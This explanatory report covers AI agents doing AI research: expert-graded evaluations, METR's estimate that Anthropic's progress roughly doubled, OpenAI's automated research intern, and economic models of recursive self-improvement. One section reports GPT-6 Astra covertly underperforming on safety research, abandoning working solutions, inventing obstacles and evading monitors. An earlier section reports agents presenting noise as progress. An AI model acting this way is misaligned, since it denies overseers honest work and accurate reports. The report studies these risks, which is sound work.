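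The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Africa added, in a comment not meant for the formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer could not have made that complaint, so the concern about bias is reasonable. But an unsupported claim of impossibility, or a main text with no plots of the results, would count against any paper. The AI reviewers, who had no competing paper, raised many of the same criticisms.

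Blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that get in.

The agent program may have held the models back. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Still, the papers were about equally poor, and the Codex run did not have this bug. After the pilots, the team had asked Fable 5 to improve the program, with little success, partly because Fable made broad changes based on a single example. More reasoning helped. The pilots ran without it and produced papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), in which agents get four hours to improve an existing training algorithm, also found that success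 was unreliable and depended heavily on reasoning effort.

The most difficult objection is that most human attempts at a discovery fail too. SDPO and the two NeurIPS submissions worked well enough for people to write them up, and nobody counted the projects that were abandoned. Neither test gave human researchers the same question, time and budget, so neither can show that an agent fails more often than a person would. The researchers behind the two submissions had also worked on them for months.

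This objection can explain why the agents found no breakthrough, but not how they behaved after failing. A good researcher whose idea has failed can try another or report the failure. In InnovationEval, the models presented noise as progress. The TabPFN agent made a general claim based on a few failures, although the task may have encouraged this by requiring a paper and giving it no option to give up. The graders mostly criticised the choice of experiments and the reasoning, which more time would not necessarily have improved.

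Members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they acknowledge. They published the reviews, the survey answers, and the logs and code they could release, so that others can check their interpretation.

### Why proofs are different

AI's results in mathematics count against the view that these models simply lack creativity. In November 2026, The Quantum Insider reported that an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem in quantum computing. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, in less time than the shadow agents were given.

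A conjecture already specifies what would count as an answer, but the Personas agent had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and what result would be interesting, and Africa criticised those decisions.

Formal proofs can also be checked more reliably than noisy experiments. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof, so one found after thousands of failures is as good as one found at the first attempt. In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of problems it had tried at about 4,000, so roughly nine in ten produced nothing worth posting, but the project was still a success. With noisy experiments, the same approach would produce many false discoveries, because the more variants an agent tries, the better the luckiest one will look.

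A proof can also establish some conclusions that an experiment cannot, such as that no object of a certain kind exists. The TabPFN agent tried to draw that kind of conclusion from a handful of failed tests, which could only show that those particular signals had not worked.

The proofs therefore show that "lack of creativity" is too broad a diagnosis. In the shadow evaluations, the agents seem to have struggled more with deciding what to do when the evidence was ambiguous. Kirgis's co-authors disagree about this, and some attribute the failures to agents getting stuck on an early belief.

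The importance of this weakness depends on how much AI research can be scored automatically. The speedrun and much efficiency work can be. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress on such work but doubt that it will lead to broad self-improvement. Their paper with Kirgis concedes that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions. Which tasks can be scored automatically may also change. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a task can look impossible to check only because current attempts are too poor to grade. It compares 12 models released over three years on one research-reproduction task and finds steady improvement that a simple pass or fail would have hidden.

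### Results from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The strongest evidence that newer models have better judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time (a compute multiplier of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

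This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final scores have doubled about every 15 months. So the models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result.

*TasteVal* tests how well models choose informative experiments, one of the skills the shadow agents lacked. But it supplies the research problem and a score, so it doesn't test whether models can choose a question or decide what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5's advantage over Opus 4.8 may extend to open-ended projects, or it may depend on having a score to work towards.

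Models have done less well in tests that give them less guidance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six LLMs with the papers that researchers published the following year. The models matched the broad directions of each field but were far behind on concrete approaches. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), a news report, describes a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges on which all five models fell below the target. The models had 12 hours with H100 chips and had to develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from Epoch.

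A direct test would give Opus 5.5 or a newer model an open-ended question and have experts grade the result. The Personas question no longer works well for this because the paper has since been published, and an agent with web access could read it. Each new round needs researchers willing to share unpublished work and spend days grading an agent's version of it.

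## AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The agents in these evaluations worked almost alone. Researchers at an AI company can hand over only the parts of a project that agents do well, so models that fail at whole projects may still speed up research a lot. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence behind these conclusions.

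### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their combined effort equaled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which also includes scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

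METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

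The hidden evidence does not necessarily settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgement on most of the rest.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's incentives are less clear. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that fast progress might appeal to investors. During the same weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down.

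### How a benchmark trend becomes an acceleration factor

An acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. To calculate one, METR needed a measure that covers several years. A single benchmark rarely works, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's index gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them to the scores that models have achieved:

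expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the sigmoid curve that ASI-ARCH also used, and *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. On a benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73% and a model at 160 should score 88%. A model at 170 would score only seven percentage points higher still, but it would also do much better on harder benchmarks, so the index can keep rising after the older benchmarks stop being useful.

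One trend line covers the models from March 2024 to October 2025, and another covers later models. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post that reworks METR's chart. Dividing that rate by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. At these rates, one year of Anthropic's recent progress equals roughly two years at the earlier pace.

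| Estimate by METR | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in one way of fitting the data. The wider range in the next row shows that choices such as which models to include matter about as much as that uncertainty. At the low end of that range, there would be hardly any acceleration.

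Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case its own trend may be the better guide. A third possibility is that Anthropic improved faster than the industry because it started from behind. A company that moves from second place to first has a steeper trend than the frontier as a whole, even if no one has changed how they do research.

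Unreleased models also affect the result. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card. With public models alone, the data could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after.

If Mythos was simply a much larger model, it could have raised the index once without making later progress any faster. METR argues in its assessment against a one-time jump alone. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits the chart quite well. That fit still includes a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than a fit with no jump. The chart has too few models to choose between these fits with much confidence.

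Even a clear doubling would need interpretation. The index covers tasks with well-specified answers, which agents in the shadow evaluations handled much better than open questions. Its points also need not represent equal amounts of research. If gaining a point near the top of the scale takes less research than gaining one lower down, the trend will steepen even if research goes no faster.

### Separating AI's part from everything else

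A steeper trend alone does not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its own index had already sped up by 90% around April 2024, about when METR's reference period begins. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. So a better training method found by people can nearly double the rate of progress.

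To estimate how much AI contributed to the more recent acceleration, METR had to account for other changes. More training compute or more researchers would also raise the index, and METR had data on both. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The remaining acceleration could come from AI assistance, another human discovery like the one in 2024, or more training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

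METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably had more influence in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the factor of 1.9, so without its help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR may have had good grounds for the 80% estimate, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so for readers it is the weakest of the main findings.

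Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, explains why AI would have to help researchers far more than twofold to double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of two inputs:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or architecture that gets more out of the same hardware. Training compute and compute multipliers multiply together, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half of the total growth rate, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total growth rate requires 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so researchers have to find multipliers three times as fast. If multipliers had supplied two thirds of the growth, researchers would have to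 find them 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about METR's figures.

Finding a multiplier takes both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of finding multipliers = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and later ones take more work. This would be like every researcher doing ten days of work a day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them because larger teams lose time to coordination.

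Cotra notes that this roughly matches informal reports by Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain. The match is weak support, though, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. A threefold rate would need only about five times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, but nearly 40 times if it were 0.3. People are also not very good at estimating how much AI speeds them up, a problem METR had already raised about an earlier survey at Anthropic.

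METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. In Cotra's formula, the most likely bottleneck is compute for experiments, as it was for the agents in the speedrun. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the speedup.

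Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the company just short of this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, and AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version that METR read was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

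METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high.

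Anthropic had also lost some of its evidence that its models were well below the threshold. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. When a model gets nearly everything right on such a test, the score can't show how much more the model can do.

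In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company's staff survey on the use of Claude provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, mainly because of other evidence. It also warned that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which is roughly what METR thinks it found at Anthropic six months later.

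In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company has already crossed it. The published numbers cannot settle this, because the interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. The result seems unlikely to reflect what METR hoped or expected to find, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

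### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic's public case relies largely on how much its engineers produce. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of this code, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

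Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model must speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A program can score this test automatically, as in the nanoGPT speedrun, so it is probably one of the tasks on which models improve fastest.

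Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, estimated how producing eight times as much code affects research output. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, Kwa applied several standard economic models and found under all of them that coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output.

The formula that Cotra used for labour and experiments can illustrate how extra code might affect a researcher's output. If coding has a weight of one third in that output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2). With a weight of one half, the output is 2.8 times as high. If some of the extra code were padding and the real increase was only fourfold, the first result would fall from 2 to 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the extra code being of equal quality, an assumption that Anthropic itself doubts.

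According to GovAI, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, a much lower figure than its share of the code. Claude can write most of a project's code without leading the project, because a person may still have planned the experiment and interpreted the result. This gap fits the ZGCM team's ratings, in which AI had far more responsibility for running experiments than for deciding on the architecture.

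### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published its own figures on September 6 in "Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI", a post Willison (2026) links to. The company announced it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. According to Fortune (2026), the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. These include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

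By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a useless experiment counts as much as a day spent finding an important bug.

If an agent's workday were worth the same as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the labour of its staff alone. By Cotra's formula, with no extra compute for experiments, that would make the search for compute multipliers about twice as fast (√4.1 ≈ 2.0), which is less than the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress. But an agent's workday could easily be worth much less than a person's on some tasks and much more on others, so the figure is a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

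OpenAI has also given a model its first "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these ratings, defines "High" as having the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's "High" depends on how much help researchers get, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the models improve, so a company could meet either one without meeting the other.

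People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, evaluate the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*. On the scale in *AutoResearch AI*, that would keep most of the work at L2, because people have to verify it. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an "automated AI researcher" that would need less supervision and set its own research questions. Even for ASI-ARCH, people decided in advance what to study.

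### Worse work that nobody noticed

Keeping the right to judge results protects a company only if its staff can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case in which staff often could not. They had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without disclosing that it was underperforming.

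To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as research on making models more capable or as safety research. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as capability research and about 10% when they were presented as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. Since the tasks were matched, a lack of skill cannot easily explain the difference.

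The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the safety tasks would look harmful out of context, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The researchers would then at least have known that they needed to explain the purpose or give the task to someone else.

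OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI had already warned in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence came largely from tests in which evaluators told the models to try. In the same overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A model can apparently follow such restrictions more often and still do worse work on a task it has doubts about.

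This failure is harder to catch than the ones in the shadow evaluations, where experts could see from the papers that the research was poor. Research often fails even when done in good faith, and Astra left about 84% of the items undone even on the capabilities tasks, so a researcher who saw only the safety results would have had little reason to suspect anything. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had given the same model comparable work described differently, which a research team would not normally do with its everyday tasks.

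## From partial automation to forecasts of recursive self-improvement

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before covers a single past year. A forecast based on it also requires assumptions about how much more of the research AI will take over, how quickly further improvements will get harder to find, and how much computing power they will need. In November 2026, forecasters who knew of the estimate gave dates from 2027 to 2040 for roughly comparable milestones, and much of that gap comes from differences in these assumptions.

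### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the research work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2, because people would still do their half at the old speed. If AI does 80% of the work, the ceiling is 1/0.2 = 5, and at 95% it is 20, so automating the last tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the first. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

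The formula gives a rough check on the claims about Anthropic. Cotra estimated that AI must have multiplied the company's research labour by about ten, which would require AI to speed up more than 90% of researchers' working time. But AI led 26% of the research in August. If it had not sped up the other 74%, the overall speed-up could not have exceeded 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35. Either AI also helps a great deal with work that people lead, or the tenfold figure is too high. AI's share is rising fast, however. It was under 1% in February, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

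The formula also assumes that a project needs the same mix of work after automation as before it. If writing experiment code takes almost no time, a team can run 20 variants instead of debating which one to run, and its real speed-up may be larger than the formula predicts. But checking AI's work is a new task that people may have to do themselves, which would reduce the speed-up.

### When better AI speeds up the search for better AI

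Amdahl's law gives the speed-up at one moment. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation:

rate of improvement in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so if A doubles, developers need half the training compute to reach the same capability. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. With λ = 0.7, twice the labour produces 2^0.7 ≈ 1.6 times as much improvement rather than twice as much, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

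Now suppose AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If it is below 1, growth slows, even though AI has replaced every human researcher. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With λ = 0.7, the next doubling takes about 23% more time. These differences compound over the ten doublings needed to make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

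| λ, with β = 1 | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take, compared with the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 times as long |
| 1.0 | The same time | 10 times as long |
| 0.7 | 23% more time than the last | 30 times as long |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. In practice λ and β would change, so a real acceleration could start and then die out.

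Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a model of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to estimate how far such an acceleration would go. They guess there is about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They hold compute constant and model only the period after AI can do all the research, so they don't estimate when AI will reach that point.

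### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments. If only one of ten possible experiments will work, an AI researcher might be able to rule out the other nine by thinking harder, or it might have no way to tell which one without running them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research effort however much of the other is added, but when σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much research effort would grow with more AI labour and the same compute, if the two start out equally important.

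| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| σ = 1, as in Cotra's formula | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

The first row uses the same arithmetic as the bottleneck formula with f = 0.5. Under that assumption, a hundredfold increase in AI labour is hardly more useful than a tenfold one.

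Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The quality of the data is uncertain, and so is whether experiments have to grow as models grow. If useful tests of new ideas always require a model near the frontier, compute becomes a tighter limit over time.

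Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that full automation could set off a rapid acceleration despite this limit. They point out that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more tests.

However, some algorithmic progress seems to help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme example in which

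capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows as well. In such a world, automated researchers could fill a library with excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for different algorithms. Past data cannot show how many they would find.

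### Estimates of the feedback

Today AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. The acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs, if

(λ/β) × u × k > 1

Here *u* is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number *k*, about 6.5, converts gains in algorithmic efficiency back into index points, so doubling A adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points. The fully automated case above corresponds to u × k = 1.

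When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so λ/β = 1. The loop then sustains itself if *u* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

One estimate of how close AI is to this threshold compares two dates. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code were released, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By the time Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain, models had risen about 16 points. Assuming no gain in February 2025, that works out to ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. Even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate the gain.

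A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With u = 0.087, the loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, so each improvement eventually leads to 0.56 times as much further improvement, then 0.56² times, and so on. Together with the original improvement, these add up to 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times the original. If people kept adding staff and compute at a steady rate, algorithms would in the long run improve at least 2.3 times as fast as without the loop. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself.

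*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev shows that progress can be fast while this number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Improvements that companies share can also push the whole industry above 1 even when no single company is above 1.

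The "below the threshold" result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, and the threshold changes a lot between them. The table keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Threshold for *u* | Does 9% exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times, pretraining only | 1.0 | 15% | No |
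| 3.5 times, all of development | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10 times, all of development | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

Other corrections have the opposite effect. The fourfold gain was in engineers' output, and if labour is only half of research effort, as in Cotra's formula, that gain doubles effort and *u* falls to about 4%. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If progress speeds up less than effort does, λ/β is lower than 1.

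Older estimates are also inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates ranged from below 1 to above 1, and they warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs are poor. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note on the 2026 paper, call its calibration "very loose". They discuss many ways an acceleration could stall, but find overwhelming evidence for none of them and conclude that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

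### What an architecture search can add to a forecast

Whitfill and Cunningham consider the link from AI capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. An architecture search can provide evidence about this link if only the LLM varies. LLMasTool ran a small test of this kind with three sizes of Qwen3. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the link is zero or negative, but they were too noisy to rank the three models. All three are also far weaker than the models that AI companies use for research.

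In LLMasTool's swap test, an algorithm that drew modules at random did better than the LLM's choice. This matters for *f* because it shows that a decision an LLM makes badly does not always have to go back to a person. Random drawing worked because a bad draw wasted only one short training run, and it would be a bad way to choose the architecture for a frontier model.

The accuracy gains are much harder to use. In these models, A measures how much training compute an algorithm saves, and there is no obvious way to convert a gain of a few points on CIFAR-100 into compute saved on a language model. The gain would also have to hold at a far larger scale, and in ASI-ARCH even a 17-fold increase scrambled the ranking of designs.

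Architecture is also only one component of A. If training has two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, Cunningham and colleagues write

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two. If each process starts with half the cost, making one of them ten times as efficient raises A only 1.8-fold, as in the bottleneck formula. They expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures. Some components also have low ceilings. A GPU program that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most.

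Architecture may not even be the most important component. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel did with the Princeton student Jerry Han, comparing datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did.

Even a gain that carried over perfectly would be small next to the overall trend. Karpathy's 20 autoresearch changes made training a small model 11% faster. If they did the same for a frontier model, they would add about 6.5 × 0.11 ≈ 0.7 index points, or roughly 17 days of progress at the older rate of 15 points a year. That gain would happen only once, while a forecast depends on how often such gains arrive and whether better AI makes them more frequent. We can't learn either from one successful search, however good the network it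 finds.

An experiment that could change a forecast would give several generations of frontier models the same search and budget, then measure how much training compute their designs save at more than one size. If each new generation saved much more than the last, that would be direct evidence of a stronger link. *TasteVal* already compares generations of models by computing time, but it measures how quickly they solve set problems, not how much they improve AI training.

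### Forecasts that moved after METR's report

Cotra's forecast starts from a tenfold gain in research labour. Better models should increase that gain, which would produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The argument relies on METR's estimate, which could be too high, and the tenfold figure depends on σ being about 1. The pace could also fall back. Cotra explains that Anthropic's human workforce is growing only at about the old rate, so as easy ideas run out, AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the current pace. Cotra expects it to keep increasing because the models are still improving.

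The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, uses a more detailed model. Its main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the team's shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member of the team expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

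METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They then made new forecasts using several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, meaning skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
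| Extend the trend in how much Anthropic staff think AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the original model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

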